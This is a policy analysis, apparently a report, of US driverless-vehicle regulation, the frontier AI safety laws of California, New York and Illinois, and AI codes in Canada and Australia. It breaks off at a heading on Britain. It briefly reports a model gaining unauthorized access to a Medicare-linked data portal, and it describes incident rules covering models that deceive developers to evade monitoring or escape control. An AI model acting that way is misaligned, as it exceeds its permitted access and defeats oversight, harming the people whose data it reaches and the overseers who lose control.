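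Officials may not use the powers a statute gives them. The Defense Production Act outlasted Order 14110, for example, but the new administration left the AI reporting rule unfinished. The cybersecurity law is harder to neglect because it places the duty on device makers. A commissioner who disliked it could tell reviewers to be lenient, but companies would still have to submit their security plans.

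## The US driverless vehicle program withdrawn in 2026

NHTSA's crash-reporting order survived the 2025 change of administration, but the agency's most ambitious plan for driverless cars was still only a proposal. On January 15, 2025, five days before President Trump took office, NHTSA proposed the ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program, or AV STEP. Joining would have been voluntary, but participants would have had to follow the program's rules. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026, before any company could enroll.

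### What AV STEP would have required

Companies could have joined at either of two levels. Step 1 was for vehicles that relied on a trained person, in the car or remote, to watch the system continuously and take over when necessary. These vehicles would not have been allowed to carry members of the public. Step 2 was for vehicles that drove without such a person.

An applicant would have submitted a safety case and an independent assessor's report on it. NHTSA wanted to examine how companies made safety decisions because it thought no available test could prove that driving software was safe. The FDA's Precertification program had also judged companies' methods, but AV STEP would have tied each decision to particular vehicles and places. A letter of admission would have set how many vehicles could operate, where, for what purposes and for how long.

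Participants would then have filed quarterly reports that included the miles they had driven, a figure the crash-reporting order does not require. They would also have reported crashes even when the automated system was off, sent video of the worst crashes, and reported traffic offenses and significant changes to their operations. NHTSA planned to publish much of this information.

In return, companies could have applied for exemptions from federal vehicle standards. NHTSA can exempt any number of vehicles for purposes such as research and demonstrations, and AV STEP would have used that power to allow some commercial service. It would also have created an exemption for companies that disable a required safety feature when they fit a driving system to an existing car.

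### Why few companies would have joined

A company gains from a voluntary program only if the program is worth more to it than its next best option, after the costs. NHTSA's own estimates allow a rough calculation of those costs. The agency put the average application at $506,732, but this counted only half of the $800,000 price of an independent assessment, on the assumption that more than half of applicants would have paid for one anyway. A company that would not have done so faced

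$506,732 + $400,000 ≈ $907,000 to apply

At Step 2 it would also have paid for quarterly reports, extra data on the driving system, reports of traffic offenses, updates and requests to change its terms:

$57,492 + $57,788 + $30,050 + $70,575 + $17,879 ≈ $234,000 a year

The first year would therefore have cost about $1.1 million. That is modest for a company running a robotaxi fleet, so the other burdens probably mattered more. A participant would have had to let NHTSA publish information about its operations, and would have needed permission to change terms it could otherwise change freely.

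The alternatives were cheaper:

| Route | Vehicles covered | Commercial service | Federal limit on numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Those that meet every federal standard | Yes | None |
| Special exemption | Those used for research, demonstrations and similar purposes | Generally no | None |
| General exemption | Those that break a standard but meet one of four legal grounds | Yes, including sale | 2,500 a year per manufacturer |
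| AV STEP exemption (proposed) | Those used for research, demonstrations and similar purposes | Some | None |

A company whose cars met the existing standards could already run them without NHTSA's approval, so AV STEP offered it little except a better reputation. NHTSA hoped that insurers, state regulators and business partners would value participation, and that competitors would follow the first companies to join. But it stressed that admission would not be an assurance of safety, which made admission less useful for advertising.

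AV STEP offered more to companies that needed an exemption, especially those building vehicles in the United States. When NHTSA proposed the program, the agency granted special exemptions only to imported vehicles. American manufacturers could request general exemptions, but NHTSA had received fewer than five such requests for automated vehicles and granted one.

### The comments

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), which represents the manufacturers of most vehicles sold in the United States, told NHTSA that it expected the burden of reporting to outweigh the benefits for most potential applicants. It also objected that companies would have to pay for an assessment before they knew what terms NHTSA would set or how many vehicles it would allow.

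Some of the Alliance's complaints concerned details that NHTSA could have changed. The Alliance wanted companies to report only traffic offenses for which police had issued a ticket, and to leave out crashes in which the automated system was off. It asked NHTSA to answer applications within 180 days or treat them as approved. It also pointed out that the rules effectively excluded Level 3 cars, most of which would be privately owned, because AV STEP required a company to keep control of each vehicle's operation.

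Other requests would have changed the program's purpose. The Alliance doubted that outside assessors could do the job and wanted manufacturers to certify their own safety cases, as they do for compliance with federal standards. It also asked NHTSA to shield participants from state and local rules as an incentive to join, whereas the proposal required participants to comply with them.

The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, wanted the program to be compulsory. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the council argued that unproven technology should not operate on public roads, where conditions are unpredictable. The council and the carmakers wanted opposite things, but both had identified the same weakness in a voluntary program. A company with something to hide could stay out, and a careful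 company had little reason to accept scrutiny that its competitors avoided.

NHTSA had considered an easier entry level, with limited reporting and no technical review, for vehicles that needed no exemption. It rejected this because the public might think those vehicles had passed a review, and because companies might choose the easier level over the demanding one. Both risks were real, but the version NHTSA proposed depended on companies volunteering for the demanding level when they could also stay out of the program.

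The earlier safety self-assessments suggest that participation in AV STEP would have been low. A self-assessment took about half as much work as an AV STEP application, which NHTSA estimated at about 1,200 hours, yet most of the developers NHTSA had identified had not published one. Taking part in AV STEP would have required about 2,100 more hours a year. NHTSA expected five applicants a year and an average of 17 participants over the first seven years.

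### The withdrawal

NHTSA withdrew the proposal in a notice dated June 26, 2026, citing its own reevaluation, the comments, and progress on other measures for automated driving. According to the fuller reasoning quoted by Crowell & Moring, NHTSA had meant the program to oversee a substantial volume of automated driving, but it concluded from the comments that there would be only "sparse participation". Commenters had also questioned the independent assessments, which NHTSA considered essential, and disagreed about whether federal or state regulators should take the lead.

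The forecast of low participation was reasonable, though NHTSA never tested it. The Alliance had an interest in lighter reporting and might have overstated its members' reluctance. But the companies with the largest fleets of compliant cars had the least to gain from joining, so even if a fair number of companies had joined, the program might have covered only a small share of the driving.

NHTSA also made the program less attractive after the comment period closed in March 2025. On April 24 it began accepting applications for special exemptions for vehicles built in the United States, and in June it announced a faster process for general exemptions. AV STEP would still have allowed larger fleets with some commercial service under the uncapped exemption power, but many companies could now get what they needed without an outside assessment or quarterly reports. Carmakers had already expressed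 reluctance in their comments, so these changes cannot be the whole explanation.

NHTSA could have responded to low participation by trying to make parts of AV STEP compulsory, as the National Safety Council wanted. Requiring companies to report their miles would probably have been the easiest part, since NHTSA already uses its investigative powers to compel crash reports. Requiring a safety case would have been harder, because a federal vehicle standard must be objective and two assessors could disagree about the same safety case. NHTSA would have needed either a new kind of standard or help from Congress. The new leadership, which wanted to remove what it saw as unnecessary barriers, showed no sign of seeking either for this program.

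### What replaced it

The replacement is a set of measures that the Department of Transportation began announcing in April 2025 as its automated vehicle framework. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes the new approach to general exemptions. The agency used to set fixed conditions for the life of a vehicle, which worked poorly for driving software because the software keeps changing. It can now issue an initial authorization for a small operation and revise it as the system improves or problems appear. AV STEP's letters of admission would have worked similarly, so part of that program's design survives for companies that need an exemption.

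Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, received an exemption in the summer of 2026. In September Techdirt, a technology blog, reported that NHTSA was investigating whether Tesla's Cybercabs in Austin broke federal safety standards, since Tesla had not gone through the exemption process. If a company could decide for itself that a car without conventional controls complied and put it on the road, NHTSA would lose the chance to attach conditions.

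The agency is also reducing the number of vehicles that need exemptions. In 2026 it proposed changes to several standards written for human drivers:

- Cars without manual controls would not need a display showing which gear they are in.
- They would not need windshield wipers or defrosters.
- The label with tire information could go on the left side of a car that has no driver's side.
- The brakes would not need a pedal, though the car would have to stop within the same distance as before.

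*The On-Ramp* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Venable, lists further changes planned for the standards on rear visibility, stability control and crash protection. These proposals would remove requirements that make little sense in a car with no driver, but would not add a test of whether the software can drive. By removing reasons to apply for an exemption, they would also take away NHTSA's opportunity to set terms for how the car operates.

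NHTSA began work on that question in March 2026, when it announced a rulemaking on performance requirements for automated driving. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the requirements would govern how the cars behave on the road. The national strategy of September 2026 promised a federal standard of driving competence. The project is at an early stage, and NHTSA still has to write a repeatable test that manufacturers cannot prepare their cars for, a problem it described in 2016.

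The agency can finish simple rules quickly. According to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), the agency published 14 final rules on June 3, 2026 to remove obsolete text from its standards and related regulations, 13 months after proposing the changes. But removing obsolete text needs little research and draws little opposition, so this is weak evidence of how long it would take to adopt a driving test.

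International rules may bring back the safety case. On June 24, 2026, two days before the date of the withdrawal notice, the United States voted for a global technical regulation on automated driving. The draft that NHTSA had put out for comment required manufacturers to have a valid safety case, a safety management system and a way to monitor vehicles after launch. The vote does not bind American manufacturers unless NHTSA writes the requirements into its own rules.

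### The SELF DRIVE Act and the fight over state law

Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, had already released a draft bill that would make the safety case mandatory for developers. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which shares its name with the bill that died in the Senate after 2017, would also create a national repository of safety data and preempt state laws on automated vehicles. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* noted that NHTSA would have to write a safety standard very different from any before it. The bill would thus address the main legal obstacle to a mandatory safety case.

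A federal standard for driving software would also give the industry uniform national rules, which AV STEP could not. Under current law, states cannot keep a different standard for any aspect of a vehicle's performance that a federal standard covers. No federal standard covers driving software, so states have written their own rules. The Alliance argued in 2025 that these differences make it harder to deploy cars nationally, particularly privately owned ones that cross state lines. It accepted that states should continue to enforce traffic laws and handle registration and licensing.

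Opponents objected, as they had in 2017, that states would lose power before a federal standard replaced their rules. Brooks, of the Center for Auto Safety, testified that the draft would let companies start commercial service without notifying the public or undergoing even a minimal federal safety evaluation. Crash reporting under the bill would also be less extensive than what NHTSA already collects. If Brooks's reading is right, a company would have to write a safety case, but no federal official would have to evaluate it before the cars carried passengers.

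Separating federal from state matters would also be difficult. California now requires companies to order their cars out of an area within two minutes of a message from local officials. The state could call this a rule about operating on its roads, while a manufacturer could call it a rule about how the car performs and cite NHTSA's July 2026 letter to developers, which described poor behavior around emergency crews as a "functional insufficiency". But Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, points out that the letter set no performance standard and only told developers to bring proposed solutions to meetings. If federal law displaced California's rule before NHTSA wrote its own, developers would have only that request in place of a binding duty. Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, has introduced a separate bill on how driverless vehicles should deal with emergency responders.

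The SELF DRIVE Act split the parties at its first vote, when a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee advanced it 12–11 on February 10, 2026. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Dingell withdrew her sponsorship and voted against the current draft, though she still expected a bipartisan law eventually. Members had objected to preemption and to what some saw as weak data requirements. Labor unions also opposed the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026), while an industry group that represents Waymo supported it.

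The committee's members agreed on other vehicle legislation. Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* described the subcommittee advancing 12 auto safety bills at the same session. The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act later cleared committee by 48–1. The SELF DRIVE Act did not advance with them, and in mid-August the bill tracker PolicySoup still listed it as in committee.

### Why trucks went further than cars

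A federal framework for driverless trucks did much better as part of a larger bill. In May 2026 Sam Graves and Rick Larsen, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, introduced the BUILD America 250 Act. It would renew federal highway and transit programs for five years and authorize $580 billion, according to the National Association of Counties (NACo, 2026). The committee approved it 62–2 on May 22. Holland & Knight described its truck provisions as the first federal regulatory framework for autonomous commercial vehicles and a shift away from state-by-state regulation.

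The truck framework also moves power toward Washington, so preemption alone cannot explain why one bill split the parties and the other did not. The most likely reason is the rest of the highway bill. Members who voted for it were voting for roads, bridges and transit in their districts. The 62–2 result does not show how many would have supported the truck provisions alone. The FDA's software policies passed in a similar way in 2022, as part of legislation that Congress could not easily let fail. The SELF DRIVE Act had no spending to attract reluctant members, and it lost its Democratic sponsor before the vote.

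States also have less authority to lose over trucking than over robotaxis. Federal regulators have long set working hours and safety rules for trucks that cross state lines, and the Department of Transportation is already preparing a rule on how carriers may operate automated trucks. Robotaxis mostly work inside one city, where local officials have to deal with them when they block streets or fire engines. California can also point to its suspension of Cruise's permits in 2023 as evidence that a state can act faster than NHTSA.

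Only the committee had voted on the bill in May, though some headlines described the vote as House passage. In July, *Graves* (Ogozalek, 2026), an E&E News article, reported that the bill would not reach the House floor until after the August recess. The existing highway programs were due to expire on September 30. In mid-November, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reported that campaigners were urging Democrats to abandon the proposal and that the party's incoming transportation leader in the House was discouraging hopes of a better one. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 will expire.

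## State laws built on AI companies' safety frameworks

While Congress argued about overriding state rules on driverless cars, three states passed laws on frontier AI. California's took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's in stages in 2027 and 2028. All three require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They leave out most of the tougher duties in SB 1047, an earlier California bill.

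### SB 1047 and the veto

In 2024 state senator Scott Wiener proposed to regulate models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have required a developer, before training began, to secure the model against theft and be able to shut down the training and every copy it controlled. The developer would also have had to write a safety protocol objective and detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it.

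The bill would have required the developer to assess, before release, whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. It would have banned release if the risk of that harm was unreasonable. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the company's compliance every year.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of Wiener's next bill, describes the rest of the scheme. It would have created a state Board of Frontier Models to help set auditing standards, and required operators of computing clusters to check whether customers meant to train a covered model. A developer whose model caused serious harm could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offense.

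California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024 despite resistance from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of large systems. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do, but he rejected the arguments that there was no problem to solve and that California should leave regulation to Washington.

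His first objection does not explain why he signed SB 53 a year later. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its main duties for companies with large revenues, so it focuses on big developers at least as much as SB 1047 did. But it requires much less of them, which suggests that SB 1047 failed more because of its strictness than its scope.

### The expert report of June 2025

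Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of how California should govern the technology. Their group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version that June. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, took no position on any bill, but proposed an approach they called "trust but verify". Their main recommendations were:

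- Companies should disclose more about their safety and security practices, their testing before release and the effects of their models.
- The law should protect whistleblowers and outsiders who test models in good faith.
- The state should collect reports of harmful incidents after release.
- Officials should be able to update the thresholds that decide which companies a law covers, and replace the measure itself if it stops working.

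Bommasani and colleagues thought the science of AI evaluation was too immature to supply the kind of evidence that medicine gets from randomized trials. They therefore accepted simulations, historical comparisons and expert reasoning as evidence, and favored policies that would generate more evidence. Unlike Gubler and Chien, who wanted agencies to test a policy on a limited group first, California's advisers wanted the state to learn by requiring disclosure from the start.

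### What SB 53 requires

Wiener's second bill passed the Senate 37–0, and the act took effect on January 1, 2026. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, together with its affiliates. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers.

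A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The framework must explain how the company sets its danger thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, how it protects model weights and how it handles risks from models it uses internally. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

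Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Smaller companies' reports cover basics such as intended uses and supported languages. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments and of outsiders' role in them. The system cards that companies often publish with their models can serve as the report.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in immediate danger. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Stolen model weights count only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a foreign government could steal a company's most capable model without the company having to file an incident report with the state. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no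 one is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

Employees who work on these risks can report serious dangers or violations without retaliation, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. A company can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement, not reporting an incident or breaking its own framework.

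Earlier drafts of SB 53, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), included annual independent audits from 2030, with a summary for the attorney general. According to the Assembly committee, the audits were removed from Wiener's bill and its maximum penalty was cut from $10 million to $1 million to address opponents' concerns. Contractors also lost whistleblower protection, including the independent testers a company hires. SB 53 therefore adopts the disclosure that Newsom's advisers wanted but only a little of the verification.

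### New York's two texts

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident, and could have been fined up to $10 million for a first violation of the transparency requirements and up to $30 million for later ones. The act also protected whistleblowers, including contractors.

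Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, but only after legislators agreed to amend it soon afterward, a common practice in New York. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributed the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger safeguards. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026.

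The amendment replaced the 2025 text with a close copy of SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats, almost word for word, California's finding that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice. The amendment also adopted California's threshold, cut the penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and removed the whistleblower section.

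New York kept some provisions that California lacks. Companies must still report incidents within 72 hours. They must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their framework, whereas California requires them only to describe their approach. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules, including further reporting requirements. Large developers fund the office and must file a disclosure statement before developing or operating a frontier model in New York. The statement is a registration that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, and it involves no judgment of whether the model is safe.

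### Illinois keeps the audit

Illinois went further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The law requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). DLA Piper (2026) found the three states' laws otherwise very similar in scope and substance.

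The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but only the disclosure statement and whistleblower duties apply from that date. The framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its penalties match New York's.

OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill, Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* reported, while the trade group Chamber of Progress called its audit requirements "all liability and no standards". Amendments addressed part of that complaint. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, they were made partly for Anthropic and clarified who can be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect trade secrets. They also ruled out lawsuits by private citizens.

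But a compliance audit is only as demanding as the framework it checks. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised without knowing whether those tests would reveal a dangerous model. SB 1047 dealt with part of this problem by requiring protocols precise enough for outsiders to check. Carmakers had similar doubts about the outside assessors in NHTSA's AV STEP program.

### What survived and what was dropped

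| Provision | SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, California (in force) | RAISE Act, New York (amended) | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework or protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, but not contractors | Dropped | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | Yes, from 2026 | Dropped (planned from 2030) | Dropped from an early version | Yes, from 2028 |
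| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Checks on customers of computing clusters | Yes | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% | $1 million (cut from $10 million) | $1 million, then $3 million (cut from $10 million and $30 million) | $1 million, then $3 million |

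The surviving duties mostly require companies to describe what they do, report on it and keep their commitments. The three duties that appear only in SB 1047 would have required companies to build specific things, barred them from releasing others or required them to investigate particular parties.

### Do legislatures enact what companies already do?

These results fit the idea that legislatures codify what leading companies already do. The legislative findings in both California and New York describe the companies' existing practice. In a letter supporting SB 53, reproduced in the Assembly committee's analysis, Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. It said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had taken similar approaches. The companies' promise at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks became law, but the release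 ban, which would have let the state challenge a company's decision to launch, did not.

Companies' existing practices explain less about the details of these laws. No company could already have been reporting incidents to California within 15 days, because the state had no office to receive the reports. Illinois's audits also go beyond what the other two states require. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but later backed SB 315, which suggests more broadly that legislatures pass what the leading developers will accept, and that existing practice is the most common reason developers accept a rule. Trade groups have had less influence over whether these bills pass. Chamber of Progress opposed both SB 53 and SB 315, and both became law.

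Four bills are too few to settle the matter, and they differ in more than how companies reacted to them. Newsom wrote in his veto message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so its governor had more to lose from a strict law than Pritzker did. But New York also has fewer leading developers than California and still cut its bill back, which weakens that explanation.

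The other explanations for stalled pilots hardly apply here. State legislatures have general power to make laws, so nobody had to find an old statute that covered AI. Turnover did not interrupt the work either. Newsom was governor for both California bills, and Wiener wrote both, so he knew why the first had failed when he wrote SB 53. No state ran a trial first to measure whether safety frameworks reduce risk. The legislatures could describe an existing practice in a bill, as Congress did with change control plans for medical software.

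### A low minimum, or a promise that binds?

Critics mainly object that these laws set the minimum too low. Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers* notes that SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and that developers only have to write and commit to their own plan. The Assembly committee acknowledged that the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose.

Suppose one company's framework promises that outside biologists will test every model before release, while another's promises outside testing "where appropriate". If both release a new model without outside testing, the first has broken its framework and could owe $1 million, but the second probably hasn't broken its own. The law therefore gives cautious companies a reason to make their frameworks vaguer, which is a serious weakness because many commitments were already too vague to check.

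Supporters reply that before 2026 a company could break even its clearest promise with little legal risk. Now the attorney general can sue, employees can report a breach, and a false statement about compliance is itself a violation. Anthropic added in its letter that competition would otherwise push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs.

The reply is convincing about promises that companies break in secret, but much less so about promises they withdraw in public. SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework, as several had weakened their promises to pause, if it publishes the change and its reasons. The $1 million penalty is also small, at most 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. Bad publicity or a lawsuit that exposes internal records would probably worry these companies more.

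States can raise a low minimum standard over time. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change who the law covers, and it has begun collecting public comments, according to its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. New York's office can add reporting duties by rule. Illinois enacted an annual audit requirement ten months after California removed one from its bill. But California's department can only recommend changes, and New York's first text shows that a governor can also weaken a standard.

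Evidence about how SB 53 works in practice is scarce, partly because the law limits what becomes public. Companies send incident reports and quarterly summaries of internal risk to the Office of Emergency Services, but these are exempt from the public records law. Starting January 1, 2027, the office must produce an annual report and the attorney general must produce one on whistleblowers, but both will contain only anonymized totals. New York's first report is due a year later.

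Those totals will be hard to interpret. If California reports no incidents for 2026, the models may have been safe, the definition of an incident may have been narrow, or companies may have failed to report them. To find out whether frameworks change behavior, a state would need to check companies' tests against their promises, which is closer to what Illinois will ask its auditors to do.

### Washington tries to override the states

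Congress could still preempt the three laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws specifically regulating AI for ten years. Supporters argued that companies could not comply with 50 different sets of rules. Opponents answered, as they had with driverless cars, that the bill removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Senators tried to save the measure by linking it to federal broadband money, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. An effort to add similar language to that year's defense bill also failed. Unlike the FDA's software policies of 2022, the measure could not pass as part of a larger bill, because governors and legislators of both parties opposed it.

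On December 11, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over AI laws and directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. States on the list risked losing some broadband funding. The order also called on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, and on White House officials to draft a preemption bill for Congress. These steps are directly relevant to laws like SB 53, which work mainly through disclosure.

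An executive order alone cannot override a state law. The administration needs an act of Congress, a valid federal rule or a court ruling that the state law is unconstitutional. To issue such a rule, the FCC would have to identify a statute that lets it regulate AI developers, and since *Loper Bright* a court would not defer to its reading of an ambiguous one. The federal government had the same problem of authority when it tried to regulate AI itself.

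The order did not stop the states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, SB 53 took effect on schedule, and Pritzker signed the strictest of the three laws the following July. Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding the three statutes, and the year's frontier AI bills were still proposals.

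The threat of preemption may have encouraged states to copy one another, since similar laws weaken the complaint that companies would face 50 sets of rules. Lawyers disagree about how similar the laws are. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork", while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes what is essentially a national framework. The laws differ mostly in how they are administered, with different deadlines and a separate office in each state. A company that meets the New York deadline and passes the Illinois audit will have done most of what California requires.

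California's emergency services office and New York's financial services office can also accept incident reporting under a federal law, rule or guidance document in place of state reporting, provided it is at least substantially equivalent. New York would still require a copy of each report.

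## AI codes and promised AI laws outside the United States

Canada, Australia and Britain also relied on voluntary practices for AI, and each government said at some point that binding rules would follow. By early December 2026, none of the three had passed a general law on the development of frontier models. By contrast, the European Union (EU) passed its AI Act first, and independent experts then wrote a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply.

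### Canada

In June 2022 the Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten privacy law for companies. AIDA would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, a term the bill left to later regulations to define. Fines for the worst offences could have reached C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever was higher. ChatGPT came out five months after the bill was introduced, so the text had nothing specific on general-purpose models.

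In September 2023, Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, introduced a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, expressly meant to apply until the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) took effect. Signatories such as Cohere, BlackBerry and Telus promised to assess risks, test systems for misuse before release and publish what their systems could and could not do, but the code set no penalty for breaking these promises.

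AIDA got stuck in committee. Critics complained that the government had consulted too few people, and that the proposed AI commissioner would work inside the department that promotes the industry. Champagne offered amendments that covered general-purpose systems, but members of Parliament spent most of 2024 on the privacy half of the bill. On January 6, 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation, and the governor general prorogued Parliament at his request, which ended the session and killed its unfinished bills, including AIDA.

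The change of leader determined when AIDA died, but the bill had already been before Parliament for two and a half years, and the next government could have reintroduced it. Evan Solomon, the AI minister under Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, chose not to. In June 2025 he said that Canada would put less weight on warnings and regulation, and that acting alone would achieve little while the United States and China resisted constraints.

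The government returned to privacy, the other subject of C-27, in June 2026, when it introduced a privacy bill, an AI strategy and a bill to keep children under 16 off social media (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). Bill C-34, another measure from that month, would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have crisis protocols for conversations about suicide or violence. One advocate quoted in paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026) thought its effect would depend on details still to come. These bills mostly concern how digital products affect the public, not how companies develop and test powerful models. On model development and testing, Solomon said in September that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners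 on AI safety*).

### Australia

Australia made the most direct link between a voluntary code and a proposed law. In September 2024, its industry minister, Ed Husic, published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten "guardrails" and, on the same day, proposed ten compulsory ones for high-risk uses and general-purpose models. Nine were the same, including testing, human oversight and record keeping. For the tenth, the standard called for consulting the people a system affects, while the proposal called for assessing whether the system conformed to the rules. A company that adopted the standard would therefore have done most of the work of complying with the proposed law in advance.

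Husic lost his cabinet post after the May 2025 election. That August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, urged it to pause the compulsory guardrails until it had worked out where existing law fell short. The government set them aside in its National AI Plan of December 2025, arguing that existing laws, such as those on consumer protection and privacy, already covered much of the harm AI could do, and that a new AI Safety Institute could help regulators find the gaps.

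The plan lasted less than a year. In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorized access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's universal healthcare system, and the government ordered a review after the company reported it. On November 10 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, whose government had shelved the guardrails, announced a law for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls from development to deployment, and report incidents quickly. A new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. The government also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, though one asked it only to consider compulsory incident reports and criminal penalties.

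Neely (2026) writes in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* that the Australian government intends to legislate in early 2027. He notes that a consultation paper in September had already proposed safety conditions for training frontier models, so the change of course began before Albanese's speech. From December 10, 2026, a narrower duty will require organizations covered by the Privacy Act to disclose in their privacy policies when software makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect someone.

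The Australian government promised a law because of an accident, and the voluntary standard had little to do with that decision. The standard was written mainly for organizations that use AI, whereas the new duties will apply to the companies that build the most powerful models. If Parliament passes the law, it will replace the standard rather than write it into law.

### Britain

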